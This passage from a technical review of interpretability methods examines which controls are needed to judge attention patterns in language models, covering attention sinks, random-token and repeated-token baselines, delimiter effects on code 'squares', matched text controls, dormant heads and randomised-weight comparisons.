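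$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{score}(i,j)\big]=\bar q^{\top}R_{j-i}\,\bar k,$$

where $R_{j-i}$ is the rotation for the distance between them. Nothing about the individual tokens is left.

The apparent slash in the four-word example at the start of the report was a coincidence of word order. This head's attention doesn't depend on the distance between tokens, so the slash disappears when we average over many sequences of four tokens drawn at random from the same four words. On average, the last token gives 0.28 of its weight to each of the three earlier positions and 0.16 to itself.

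The method has limits. Softmax is not linear, so the average of many attention patterns is not the pattern that the average scores would produce. In later layers, the vector at each position contains information from earlier tokens, so queries and keys are no longer independent and the formula fails. The average still isn't tied to any particular sequence, however. An average can also show a moderate weight that no single prompt produces. Researchers who use the method should report both the average and how much the patterns vary between prompts.

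### Attention sinks under two kinds of noise

Attention sinks are a harder test of the view that patterns surviving noise can be real, because a sink seems to contribute little. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, measured sinks by averaging the weight each head gives to the first of 64 tokens. They counted a head as having a sink if that average was above 0.3. Attention spread evenly would give an average of 0.074. They scored a whole model by the percentage of its heads that had a sink.

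They compared natural text with a random-token input and with an input that repeated a single randomly chosen token for the whole sequence. The second input differs from the repeated random tokens defined earlier.

| Model | Natural text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 77.00% | 70.29% | 62.28% |
| Mistral-7B | 97.49% | 75.21% | 0.00% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 92.47% | 90.13% | 0.00% |
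| LLaMA3-8B | 99.02% | 91.23% | 0.00% |

Random tokens and a repeated token both lack grammar and meaning, but they give opposite results in three of the four models. A researcher who used only random tokens would conclude that sinks hardly depend on the text. If the researcher had used only a repeated token, they could argue that sinks disappear without real text and are therefore a sign of meaningful computation, which is how Katzy and colleagues reasoned about squares.

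The sink vanishes because nothing distinguishes the first token from the others. Suppose the input is the word "home" repeated 64 times. In the first layer, all 64 tokens have the same vector and therefore the same value. A weighted average of identical values is that same value, whatever the weights, so every head's output is the same at every position. The rest of the layer processes each position separately in the same way, so the next layer also receives 64 identical vectors, and the same thing happens there. Rotary encoding doesn't make the vectors differ, because it changes the weights but not the values. GPT2-XL adds a learned vector for each position before the first layer, so its 64 vectors are never identical and most of its sinks remain.

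The process that creates the sink still runs, though. In the Mistral and LLaMA models, early layers give the first token's vector a few very large entries, which later heads respond to. Gu and colleagues report that when one token fills the sequence, every position acquires these entries and the attention spreads across all the positions. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, traced the steps in LLaMA2. The first attention layer marks the first token, and a neuron in a later layer responds to the mark by adding very large values to that token's vector. The first layer doesn't distinguish a long run of identical tokens from a first token, so it marks the whole run. When the group set the output of the responsible neurons to zero, the oversized vectors shrank for both the first token and the repeated ones.

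So the 0.00% in the table means that the pattern doesn't stand out, even though the mechanism behind it is active at every position. This is a problem for any argument that relies on a pattern disappearing. A control input can make the pattern disappear by triggering the same computation everywhere, and the attention pattern alone isn't enough to distinguish this from the computation being absent.

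### What makes the first token special

That doesn't explain why the first layer marks the first token, or why random tokens don't interfere. Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) tested three possible explanations in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, using the same measure of sinks on Wikipedia text.

One candidate is the special marker that many models place at the beginning of a text. The group swapped this marker with the 16th token. In Llama-2-7B, 76% of heads then had a sink at position 16, but 92% still had one at position 1, where an ordinary token now stood, so both the marker and the position matter. The marker mattered much more in Mistral-7B, where 98% of heads had a first-position sink with the marker in its usual place and only 3% did when the group removed it. A random-token test on Mistral could therefore find sinks in nearly all heads or almost none, depending on whether the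 researcher left the marker in front of the random tokens. Reports of such tests ought to state whether the marker was present.

Rotary encoding is another possible cause of sinks. To test this, the group gave the first token's key the rotation of a randomly chosen later position. The share of heads with a sink fell only from 93.1% to 92.7% in Llama-2-7B, and it didn't fall substantially in any of the five models. The test changed only the key's rotation, so it doesn't rule out every effect of rotary encoding, but it makes position an unlikely main cause of sinks, which differ from slashes in this respect.

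The remaining candidate is the causal mask. The first token can attend only to itself, so its attention output is its own value, while every later token receives a mixture of values. To test this, the group forced the 16th token to attend only to itself. The share of Llama-2-7B's heads with a sink at that position rose from under 1% to 84%. It rose to 74% in Llama-3.2-3B, 51% in Qwen2-7B, 47% in Pythia-1B and 15% in Mistral-7B. Applying the change only in layers 1 to 3 produced at least 90% of the full effect, which fits with the early marking that Yona and colleagues describe.

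Kiya and colleagues think the unmixed value is what matters. A sequence of one repeated token is a good test, because attention is spread out but every output is still a single unmixed value. All five models had a sink measure of zero on such sequences. The group then inserted one different token at the first, second or third position, so mixing began soon after the start. Sinks returned at the first position in 68% to 80% of heads in the two Llama models and 42% to 55% in Qwen2-7B. The effect was weak in Mistral-7B, at 7% to 16%, and almost absent in Pythia-1B, at under 1%. The explanation therefore has good support in three models and much less in the other two.

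This explanation also accounts for the random-token results. The causal mask lets the first token attend only to itself, whatever that token is, while later positions receive a mixture of different tokens. Random tokens destroy grammar and meaning but preserve this difference, whereas repeating a single token removes it. Whether a pattern survives a given kind of noise depends on whether the noise preserves the pattern's cue, which researchers usually don't know in advance.

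### Are these patterns intrinsic to the architecture?

A pattern that survives random tokens could come from either the architecture or the learned weights, because random tokens change neither. Cheng and colleagues conclude that slash dominance is "intrinsic to the model architecture" because slashes survive random tokens. They also describe it as intrinsic to the model, as if the two claims were the same.

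Comparing two heads in the same layer shows that architecture can't be the whole explanation. In Gemma-7B's first layer, head 4 attends to the current token with an average weight of 1.000, and head 7 attends to the previous token with a weight of 0.904. The two heads have the same architecture and rotary frequencies and differ only in their weights. Learned quantities also help explain near-identical queries. In the first layer of Gemma and Llama, the learned vectors for tokens share a direction that the head's matrices pick out. In Qwen, the main cause is a large learned vector that the head adds to every query or key.

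The group's own theorem supports the same conclusion. It concerns a small two-layer transformer whose first-layer query weights start at zero, so all scores are initially equal and there is no slash. In the training task, each label immediately follows its input, and the group proves that under certain conditions training leads the first layer to attend almost entirely to the previous token. They add that if the label came $\Delta$ tokens after its input, by the same reasoning, training would produce a slash at distance $\Delta$, so the slash's position depends on the training data even with the same architecture.

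The group's explanation of slashes depends on the architecture because it requires rotary encoding. They expect that heads in models with no positional encoding, or with position vectors added only at the input, may depend more on context, so slashes in those models might survive random tokens less well.

Direct evidence about sinks comes from training experiments. Gu and colleagues trained small models of about 60 million parameters, not counting token vectors, for 20,000 steps. Sinks appeared only after 1,000 to 2,000 steps, although the architecture was the same from the start. Changing the training sequences could also move the sink. When they replaced the first two tokens of every training sequence with random ones, 14% of heads had a sink on the second token and 2% on the first. When they put a fixed token in the second or third position throughout training, the sink moved to that token.

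The choice of softmax did matter. Sinks formed under all six treatments of position that the group tried, including none at all, but they nearly disappeared when softmax was replaced with a function that does not force each row of weights to sum to one. In models with a billion parameters, the share of heads with a sink fell from 45% to 2%, while prediction error barely changed. Under softmax, a head with nothing relevant to attend to still has to put its weight somewhere, and Gu and colleagues argue that it goes to the sink. To support this, they gave each head an extra key whose value was fixed at zero, so attention to it added nothing to the output. Sinks then formed on the extra key in 73% of heads and on the first token in none, with no loss in performance.

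On this account, a sink is a learned way for a head to contribute very little, and is neither an artefact of plotting or clustering nor a sign that the head is analysing the first token. The group leaves open whether sinks help models on practical tasks.

A pattern that survives random tokens probably originates somewhere in the trained model, but the test does not show where. Checkpoints from early in training, or a control model with randomised weights, can help separate the effects of the weights from those of the architecture.

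### Which heads should survive

It would be useful to predict, before running the test, which patterns will survive noise. *Why Attention Patterns Exist* offers a starting point with TAPPA, a framework that distinguishes predictable patterns, such as slashes and stripes, from unpredictable ones that look random. TAPPA attributes the difference to how similar a head's queries are from one token to the next.

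Together with the results on slashes and sinks, this suggests that whether a head's pattern survives noise depends on how its queries and keys vary across tokens. If both are nearly the same for all tokens, only distance can make the scores differ, so the head's slash should survive. If the queries are similar and one key stands out, the head produces a stripe, which should survive as long as the noise preserves whatever makes that key stand out. If the queries differ from token to token, attention goes to whichever keys match, so replacing the tokens should scatter it.

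The prediction depends on why a head's queries are similar. Some heads, such as the slash-dominant ones, have weights that discard the differences between tokens, so their queries should remain similar on any input. Other heads may have similar queries on ordinary text only because neighbouring tokens belong to the same sentence or topic. Random tokens remove that continuity, so such a head could look predictable on text but lose its pattern on random tokens. Measuring query similarity on both inputs would distinguish the two kinds of head, and it takes no more passes through the model than the noise test.

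The squares in the code models are probably more like the heads that rely on continuity. A square below the diagonal requires a run of neighbouring tokens to attend to the same earlier run, so their queries must be similar within the run and different outside it. Random tokens contain no such runs, so the squares should disappear whether the head groups related statements or simply has similar queries for tokens near each other in a Java file.

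## The view that uniform random tokens are the wrong comparison

A square might disappear under random tokens because the head was analysing the program, or because random tokens contain no line breaks. Uniform sampling removes both the program and the line breaks, along with nearly everything else that distinguishes a Java file from a list of vocabulary entries. The objection to the uniform baseline is that researchers can't tell which of these losses made the square disappear. This is how the limit on the likelihood ratio described earlier arises in practice. To raise that limit, researchers need inputs that keep the features incidental shapes depend on and remove the features computational shapes depend on.

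### What uniform sampling removes

A small number of tokens make up much of ordinary text. A uniform draw gives a semicolon the same probability as a word fragment the model saw only a few times in training, so the rarest half of the vocabulary supplies about half of a random input. Rare tokens cause problems in other work too. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026), which studies how models represent token frequency, restricts its analysis to the more frequent tokens because vocabularies have long tails of poorly estimated ones. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) is about detecting tokens that a model barely trained on. If such tokens made up 1% of a vocabulary (an illustrative figure), 92% of random 256-token inputs would contain at least one. A head may respond to such a token differently from how it responds to anything in real code.

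Random inputs also contain almost no repetition. The models Katzy's group studied have a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, according to *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024), so any two uniform draws match with a probability of 1 in 49,152. An input of 256 tokens contains 32,640 pairs, so it has 0.66 matching pairs on average, and about half of such inputs have none. Java code constantly repeats variable names and types, as well as brackets and semicolons. A head that links each use of a name to an earlier use would have nothing to link in about half of the random inputs.

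Random tokens also remove word order, grammar and meaning, which are the losses researchers usually have in mind when they use noise. The noise inputs may also have lacked the special markers that StarCoder2's training uses to show the model where a gap is. Katzy and colleagues added these markers when they hid a span of code, but they describe the noise inputs only as uniform draws from the whole vocabulary and do not mention adding markers. Because the markers separate the code before the gap from the code after it, a head that treats the two parts differently could produce a large square where one part attends to the other. That square would vanish from any input without markers.

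### Line breaks and the squares in Java

Line breaks and brackets are a good test case because they divide a program into runs of tokens, which are necessary for a square. If a head let every token in a line attend to the tokens of an earlier line, its pattern would contain a rectangle for each such pair of lines, with edges at the line breaks. The rectangle would be roughly square if the two lines were similar in length.

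In a uniform input of 256 tokens, the expected number of occurrences of any particular token, such as a plain line break or a single closing bracket, is

$$\frac{256}{49{,}152}=\frac{1}{192}\approx0.0052.$$

That is one occurrence in every 192 inputs, or about 52 in the 10,000 noise inputs each model received. If a line of Java takes about ten tokens, a real input of the same length has about 25 line breaks.

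The calculation is for a single token, but the vocabulary probably has many that contain a line break. StarCoder2 uses the text splitter from GPT-2, an earlier language model. This splitter keeps a line break together with most of the indentation that follows it, so a line break plus seven spaces can be one token and a line break plus eleven spaces another. If 100 tokens contained a line break, a random input would have 0.52 of them on average, and 59% of inputs would have none. With 500 such tokens, the average would be 2.6. The vocabulary would need about 4,800 of them, nearly a tenth of its tokens, for the average to match the 25 line breaks in the Java file. The splitter also keeps runs of punctuation together, so a closing bracket and a semicolon can share a token. Brackets may be less scarce than line breaks, since many code tokens include one, but in a random input they would not open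 and close in order.

The squares could therefore have vanished because the noise contained too few delimiters, though nobody appears to have tested this. If that is the reason, the squares could still be meaningful, since a head might use line breaks to group related statements. But a head that merely reacts to punctuation would also lose its squares under noise, so their disappearance would not distinguish the two.

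Three tests could check the hypothesis. The easiest uses the existing noise inputs. Some of them contain line breaks by chance, and if the hypothesis is right, those should show more squares than the others, probably few and large because the breaks are far apart. A second test would keep every delimiter of a real Java file in its place and replace all the other tokens with random ones. If the squares returned, delimiters alone would be enough to produce them. The third would remove the line breaks from a real program. Java doesn't require them outside comments and a few kinds of string, so once the comments are gone, joining all the lines with spaces leaves a program that does the same thing. This would remove the squares that depend on the layout but keep those that depend on brackets or grammar.

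The name "square" may also cover more than one kind of behaviour. *Pattern-Based Matrix Analysis Under Permutations* (2026), which fits template shapes to attention patterns, found that most patterns it labelled as blocks came from heads that attend to a wide window of recent tokens. These heads don't need delimiters, so their patterns might well still appear on random tokens. Researchers who test the delimiter hypothesis would first have to check that their squares have edges at line breaks or brackets in real code.

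### A ladder of matched controls

The second and third tests are matched controls. Researchers in several fields have built similar controls, which can be ordered roughly by how much of the original text they keep.

| Input | What it keeps | What it destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform random tokens | Length and vocabulary | Everything else |
| Frequency-matched sampling | How common each token is, on average | Order, and the particular mix of tokens in one file |
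| Shuffled text | The exact tokens of one file, with their repeats | Order |
| Text resampled from short sequences | Order over a few tokens | Structure over longer distances |
| Grammatical nonsense | Grammar, function words and punctuation | Meaning |
| Single-word substitution | Everything except one word | The relations that word takes part in |

Frequency-matched sampling requires an estimate of how common each token is. *The Direction of Ignorance* obtains one by counting. If token $w$ occurs $n_w$ times in a large sample of text, its probability is

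$$p(w)=\frac{n_w}{\sum_v n_v}.$$

A researcher studying StarCoder2 would count tokens in Java files and then draw the token at each position independently, according to those frequencies. If a plain line break made up 4% of Java tokens, it would occur about ten times in 256 draws, compared with 0.005 times under uniform sampling, and those ten line breaks would supply around 50 matching pairs. Barely trained tokens would almost disappear. If a square reappeared with these sequences, it would not depend on token order or grammar, but it would still be unclear whether it depended on delimiters or repetition.

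Shuffling the tokens of a single file preserves a little more. It keeps the file's own variable names, each appearing as many times as before, so anything that depends only on which tokens are present should also survive.

Resampling from short sequences restores local order in stages. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (2026), a study of the reasoning text that models write before an answer, cut this text into blocks of $n$ words and shuffled the blocks. With $n=1$ this is an ordinary shuffle. In an input of 256 tokens, blocks of 2 keep about half of the neighbouring pairs together, blocks of 8 keep 88% and blocks of 16 keep 94%. The study measured how much of the lost performance each block size recovered, and the same calculation would work for a pattern. If $f_n$ is the share of inputs with a square at block size $n$, and $f_{\text{real}}$ is the share on intact files,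 the recovery is

$$R(n)=\frac{f_n-f_1}{f_{\text{real}}-f_1}.$$

If squares appeared in 4% of fully shuffled files, 31% of files shuffled in blocks of 16 tokens and 40% of intact files, the recovery at 16 tokens would be 27/36, or 0.75. Most of the structure that the square depends on would then be within about a line and a half of code.

Researchers call grammatical nonsense "Jabberwocky", after Lewis Carroll's poem, and commonly make it in one of two ways. *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models* (2026) shuffled nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs within fine categories, such as plural nouns or past-tense verbs, so that subjects and verbs still agreed. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) replaced these words with invented ones of similar length and spelling. It also built versions in which exactly one noun, verb or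 adjective was replaced. Invented words are a problem for attention studies because the tokenizer is likely to split them into more pieces than real words, which changes the size of the attention pattern.

Grammatical but meaningless text is easier to generate in Java than in English, because a program can replace the names in a file without changing its syntax. Using the same replacement for every occurrence of a name removes its meaning but keeps the pattern of repetition. Choosing a new replacement at each occurrence removes the repetition too.

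The following invented figures show what these controls could add. Each column gives the share of inputs on which a different head produces squares.

| Input | Head that groups tokens by line | Head that follows Java's grammar | Head that matches names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact Java | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| New name at every occurrence | 40% | 38% | 2% |
| Shuffled Java | 28% | 1% | 3% |
| Random tokens with Java's delimiters in place | 38% | 3% | 0% |
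| Uniform random tokens | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The uniform row is the same for all three heads, although only two of them use anything in the program beyond its layout. Each of the other controls would give different results for at least two of the heads.

Real results would be less tidy, because the controls do not form a strict order. Grammatical nonsense, for example, can lose repeated names that shuffled text keeps. A shape may also depend on two properties together, so restoring only one would not bring it back. Shapes also vary between ordinary texts. *Pattern-Based Matrix Analysis Under Permutations* gave three models 20 prompts each and compared every head's label on each prompt with that head's most common label. Heads dominated by an attention sink matched in 96% to 99% of cases, but other heads matched in only 64% to 74%. A head that loses its usual shape on one control input may therefore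 be showing ordinary variation, so a study should include a second set of real files to measure that variation.

### Matched controls in studies of attention

Few studies have run several of these controls on attention, and those that have did not track shapes such as squares. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, by Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), has the most systematic comparison. For each token in a document, they averaged the attention it receives over all heads and reading positions. They then tested whether different models rank the tokens of the same document in the same order, after removing the effect of position. They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones.

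Among models that share the tokenizer of the Pythia family, agreement was 0.83 on real text, 0.72 on text with shuffled words and 0.60 on random tokens. Text with shuffled characters fell between the last two. The random-token figure is surprisingly high, because models compared on two different documents agree at only about 0.02. More than two thirds of the agreement therefore remains without word order, grammar or meaning, and what remains probably comes from properties of individual tokens. Only the drop from real text to shuffled words is secure. The group cut inputs at 2,048 tokens, which cover fewer characters in scrambled text than in real text, so it calls the other gaps provisional.

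Maiorca and colleagues also checked whether delimiters were responsible. When they left punctuation and white space out of the comparison, agreement across 67 models rose slightly, from 0.867 to 0.873. This doesn't settle the question about squares, because the punctuation was still in the models' input. A test of the delimiter hypothesis would have to remove delimiters from the input or add them to noise.

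Different kinds of noise can also push attention in opposite directions. In *Input Perturbations Propagate Differently*, a personal project on the smallest version of GPT-2, emilyzfliu measured how widely each head spreads its attention on Wikipedia text cut to 128 tokens. Shuffling tokens made many heads spread their attention more widely. Replacing random characters mostly made heads concentrate on fewer tokens, and replacing whole tokens with uniform random ones had mixed effects. The replacement rate was adjustable, and varying it would also be useful in the noise task. If a researcher replaced 5% of a Java file's tokens, then 10%, and so on, a square that disappeared at 5% would depend on something more fragile than one that lasted to 50%.

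Some attention gets stronger as the text becomes more corrupted. *Word Form Matters* (2025) scrambled the letters inside words and measured how much attention each head gave to the form of the scrambled word. With more scrambling, this attention increased and involved more heads. A researcher who looked only for patterns that disappear when text is corrupted would miss these heads, even though they respond to the input.

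The closest controls are nearly identical to the test input. *France or Spain or Germany or France* (2026) studied how models handle sentences that repeat an item in a list of alternatives, using closely matched sentences as controls. Induction heads in Llama2-7B attended strongly to the repeated item in the critical sentences but not in the controls. Because so little else differs between the sentences, this comparison supports a much more specific conclusion than random tokens could, namely that the heads respond to that repetition in that position.

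A pattern or component that survives a matched control can be just as informative. *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (2025) found neurons that matter for sentences with ordinary, hierarchical grammar, but those neurons might simply respond to familiar language. The study repeated the search on Jabberwocky sentences and found neurons that overlapped to a significant extent with the original ones, so familiar meaning could not be the whole explanation. Random tokens could not have tested this, because they have no grammar for the neurons to respond to.

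### A precedent from BERT and RoBERTa

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Syntactic Probing Correctness and Robustness with Control Tasks*, give the clearest example of matched controls changing a conclusion about attention heads. They ranked the 144 heads of BERT, and those of the related model RoBERTa, by how well each tracks a relation between words. The five relations included those between a verb and its subject and between a verb and its object.

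The ranking methods were of two kinds. One predicted the verb's partner from the amount of attention between the verb and each other word. The other hid the verb and picked the word whose attention changed most. Each kind also had a version that accounted for the size of the value vectors. A prediction counted as correct if the true partner was among a head's top three candidates.

Methods from different families should roughly agree on which heads matter, but the rank correlation between them was never above 0.38 for BERT or 0.49 for RoBERTa. The group suspected that many high-ranking heads were connecting words that often occur together, whether or not the words stood in the relation.

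The group built two controls to find such heads. In the first, it replaced one of the two words with another form of the same word, so that "members introduced legislation" became "members introduction legislation". This keeps the topic and nearly all the words but makes the sentence ungrammatical. In the second, it left the sentence unchanged but paired the verb with an unrelated word and wrongly labeled the pair as subject and verb. A head that tracks the relation should do badly on both controls, so the group ranked heads lower if they did well on them.

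With both controls, the correlation between the two families rose by between 0.10 and 0.79 for BERT and between 0.14 and 0.53 for RoBERTa. The rankings also became less sensitive to the choice of sentences. Correlations across subsets that differed in sentence length, number of clauses and distance between the related words rose from 0.22–0.38 to 0.75–0.96.

The five BERT heads ranked highest by the simplest method supposedly tracked grammar, but they were more accurate when a substituted word broke it. They found the right partner in 54% of the grammatical sentences and 68% of the ungrammatical ones. After the correction, the new top five scored 55% and 53%. On pairs of words that rarely occur together, accuracy rose by an average of 9 percentage points for BERT and 4 for RoBERTa.

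Some of the added agreement may be automatic, because the group corrected all the rankings with the same control sentences. The gain on rare pairs is harder to explain this way. Ma and colleagues also tried an older, less specific control that assigns labels at random. Used alone, it raised the correlations across subsets to between 0.51 and 0.60, which was better than no control but not as good as the controls aimed at a particular confusion.

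The group was scoring heads on a known relation, but nobody knows yet which relation to look for in the squares. A cleaner ranking also doesn't show whether the model uses the heads. *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (2026) found that disrupting heads that specialise in syntax affected the model's grammatical predictions more than disrupting random heads did, but only on one of two measures.

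### Heads that go idle on ordinary text

An attention pattern can vanish even when the control text is meaningful. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai and colleagues, 2024) describes such a case in Llama 2-7B (head 25 of layer 16, counting from zero). The head attends to various tokens in code samples from GitHub, but on prose from Wikipedia it puts its attention on a sink and contributes almost nothing. Setting the head's output to zero made the model's predictions much worse on GitHub text and hardly changed them on Wikipedia text.

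If a researcher had found this head's pattern on code and used Wikipedia as the baseline, the pattern would have disappeared, even though Wikipedia has plenty of grammar and meaning. That would have shown only that Wikipedia lacks whatever activates the head, and random tokens may lack it too. The group chose this head because the condition that activates it was easy to interpret, and reports that many other heads depend on context in less obvious ways.

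Guo and colleagues reproduced the behaviour in a model small enough to understand fully. They generated strings from 64 characters, choosing each character according to how often it follows the previous one in Shakespeare. Three of the characters were triggers, and the character after a trigger was a copy of the one before it. The model's single attention head learned the copying, while the rest of the model learned which characters usually follow which. The head attended to the previous character at a trigger and to the marker at the start of the string everywhere else, where there was nothing to copy.

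The triggers were the three most frequent characters, and uniform sampling suppresses frequent tokens the most. In a vocabulary of 64 the effect is modest, since three triggers would still fill about 5% of a random string. In a vocabulary the size of StarCoder2's, only about one in 64 random inputs of 256 tokens would contain any of three trigger tokens. A head that worked this way would look idle on 98% of random inputs, however important it was on real code.

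A follow-up, *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026), reports an experiment close to one that would test the delimiter hypothesis. Its inputs have random content, apart from one token with a trigger flag. Over 1,000 test inputs with the trigger in the eighth position, the other positions attended to the first token, with negligible variation across inputs. The model had learned to ignore the random content until a trigger appeared. By analogy, a few well-placed line breaks in a random input might activate a head that produces squares.

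Researchers can also check the attention patterns they already have on random tokens for signs of idle heads. If a bright stripe on the first token replaces the square, the head is probably dormant because its trigger is missing. If the attention scatters instead, the head may still be active but have no matches to attend to. Reporting only that the square is absent doesn't distinguish these cases. A head can also be idle on the real text and active on the control, as the induction heads described earlier show.

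### The case for starting with uniform noise

Defenders of uniform noise can accept most of these criticisms and still use it. To build a matched control, researchers have to guess which properties matter, such as whether to preserve line breaks or put nouns and verbs in separate categories. If they guess wrong, they can miss the real cause. Uniform noise doesn't require this guess, and researchers can then use more specific controls to track down any dependence it reveals.

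A uniform random-token baseline also suits Katzy and colleagues' aim of selecting heads for closer study, as a first screen. If an attention shape appears as often on uniform tokens as on Java, there is little reason to test whether it depends on grammar or variable names. Researchers can save the more careful controls for shapes that disappear on uniform tokens.

The saving depends on assuming that an attention shape that persists when all of the text's structure is removed will also persist when only some of it is. That is usually reasonable, but some attention appears only when the text is damaged, as with the heads in *Word Form Matters* that respond to scrambled words. A shape seen on both Java code and random tokens could have a different cause in each.

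The ease of generating uniform random tokens is a weaker reason to use them than it seems, because some matched controls are almost as easy to produce. Katzy and colleagues already had the Java files, and shuffling a file's tokens takes one line of code. Adding one more control to their 11 tasks would increase the work of collecting patterns by about 9%. Frequency-matched sampling only requires counting the tokens in the files once. Only grammatical nonsense takes much effort, and it takes less for Java than for English. A researcher who has time to test uniform noise therefore also has time to test shuffled files and noise with the delimiters left in place, which would directly test the simplest alternative explanation of the squares.

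## The view that the model and the analysis need their own controls

Researchers who take this view want separate controls for the model and the analysis. Shuffled files and delimiter-only noise could show which properties of a Java program the squares depend on, but these tests all use the same trained model, encoder and clustering method. They can't show whether an untrained model with the same architecture would also produce squares on Java, or whether the clustering would return neat groups from data that has none.

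### The dead salmon and the random BERT

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran a standard analysis of the time. The analysis found spots in the fish's brain whose activity supposedly predicted the emotional content of the photographs. It tested a great many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

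*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper, applies the same idea to neural networks. Its demonstration used a BERT model with entirely random weights and 300 sentences from film reviews. The researchers averaged the token vectors of each sentence, then checked in every layer whether the main directions in which these averages varied correlated with the review's sentiment. Some correlations passed the usual threshold of p < 0.05. A simple classifier trained on the same vectors also predicted the sentiment better than chance.

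The paper deliberately omits a correction for multiple tests and says that one would probably remove the correlations. The classifier's success is harder to dismiss because it may not be due to chance. A random network scrambles its input without erasing it, so a classifier can still learn that "awful" and "wonderful" tend to occur in different reviews. The classifier does better than guessing, but that isn't evidence that the network has computed anything about sentiment.

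### Testing against randomised models

The remedy is to compare the trained model with random networks instead of with guessing. A researcher chooses a number $T$ that measures how well an explanation fits, such as the accuracy of the classifier, and computes it for the trained model. The researcher then draws $B$ models of the same architecture with random weights and repeats the whole analysis on each. The p-value is

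$$\hat p=\frac{1+\#\{b:\,T_b\ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1},$$

where $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the result for the trained model, $T_b$ is the result for random model $b$, and # counts the random models that do at least as well as the trained one.

The ones added to the numerator and denominator count the trained model itself. If training made no difference to $T$, the trained model would be equally likely to take any rank among the $B+1$ models, so it would come first with probability $1/(B+1)$. With 99 random models, the smallest possible p-value is 1/100, or 0.01. If three of the 99 matched or beat the trained model, the p-value would be 0.04. Twenty random models are enough to get below 0.05, since 1/21 is about 0.048.

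*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports this test on three kinds of classifier, each with 100 random models. On sentiment, every layer of BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random models. On labeling words as nouns, verbs and so on, only the middle layers were distinguishable. The other layers may still contain the information, because much of it is already available from the tokens and random layers pass it on.

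The third experiment used place names and a small model, Pythia-160M. The classifier predicted each place's latitude and longitude. The random models kept the trained model's token vectors but had random layers. The classifier explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates from the token vectors alone, and about 38% from the output of the last random layer. It did clearly better on the trained model's final layers than on the random models', so training had added something there, but far less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

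The test is harder to apply to squares than to classifiers, because a head in the trained model has no matching head in a random model. The fifth head of layer 10 may have a particular function in the trained model, but "fifth" is an arbitrary label in a random one. A researcher could instead find the head with the most squares in each model and use its rate as $T$. Suppose this head produces squares on 40% of Java files in the trained model, and no head in any of 99 random models exceeds 6%. The p-value is then 0.01, and searching through hundreds of heads does not exaggerate the result, because the search is the same in every model. With 1,000 Java files per random model, this would take 99,000 passes, fewer than the 110,000 that Katzy and colleagues needed for the inputs to each trained model.

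### Where noise inputs and random weights disagree

A result can pass the noise test and fail the random-weight test. The best example comes from research on sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that rewrite a model's internal vectors as combinations of a few features from a large set. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to a recognisable concept. To check, they have a language model read texts in which a feature is active and explain the feature. They then measure how well a language model can use the explanation to predict which tokens activate the feature.

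Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three random-weight versions. One had the weights from the start of training. The other two had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, and one of these kept the trained token vectors. They also ran the trained model on noise as a control, giving every token a new random vector each time it occurred.

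On ordinary text, the explanation scores were often similar for trained and random-weight models, while the noise control scored close to chance. If the group had run only the noise control, the scores would have looked like a good sign of learned computation because they fell when the input was meaningless. Katzy and colleagues reasoned the same way about squares. But the random-weight results show that, in many settings, structured input was enough to produce similar scores without training.

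The group's noise is more destructive than random tokens, because a random token has the same vector every time it occurs. The similarity also depended on model size. Random-weight versions of the smallest models scored relatively low, and the gap between trained and random-weight models narrowed as size increased. This fits an earlier study of one-layer transformers, in which the scores separated trained models from random ones.

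Heap and colleagues (ICLR 2026) found that another measure did separate the trained models from those with random weights, and they don't conclude that sparse autoencoders fail to find learned features. They computed the entropy of each feature's activity across tokens, which is zero if the feature responds to a single token and grows as its activity spreads over more. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models but tended to stay low in the random ones. For example, one feature in a random-weight model responded only to the word "tasks", whereas one in the trained model responded to "Development" and "Authority" in phrases about economic development. Features that respond to one word are easy to explain, so they score well without reflecting much computation.

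Katzy and colleagues ran trained models on Java and on random tokens. They do not report results for an untrained model on Java, the combination that exposed the problem in Heap's experiment. If they ran it, they would need to measure both how many squares there are and what determines where they fall, because two models could produce the same number of squares for different reasons.

### What attention looks like without training

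Few studies directly compare attention patterns in trained and untrained models. Kovaleva and colleagues used a BERT with random starting weights to compare scores on language tasks, not attention patterns. After fine-tuning on a sentiment task, it scored 80.5%, compared with 92% for the pretrained model.

*Is BERT a Cross-Disciplinary Knowledge Learner?* (2021) compares the attention patterns themselves. It gave protein data to BERT, to a model trained on proteins and to a model with random weights. Within each layer, it paired the heads of two models so that the total difference between their patterns was as small as possible. In almost all layers, BERT's patterns were closer to those of the random model than to those of the protein model.

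That result may not show that BERT's patterns on proteins owe little to training, because the distance measure, which adds up the absolute differences between weights, makes flat patterns look similar to other patterns. If one head spreads its attention evenly over the first half of the input and another does so over the second half, their rows are 2 apart, but each is only 1 away from a row that spreads its attention evenly over the whole input.

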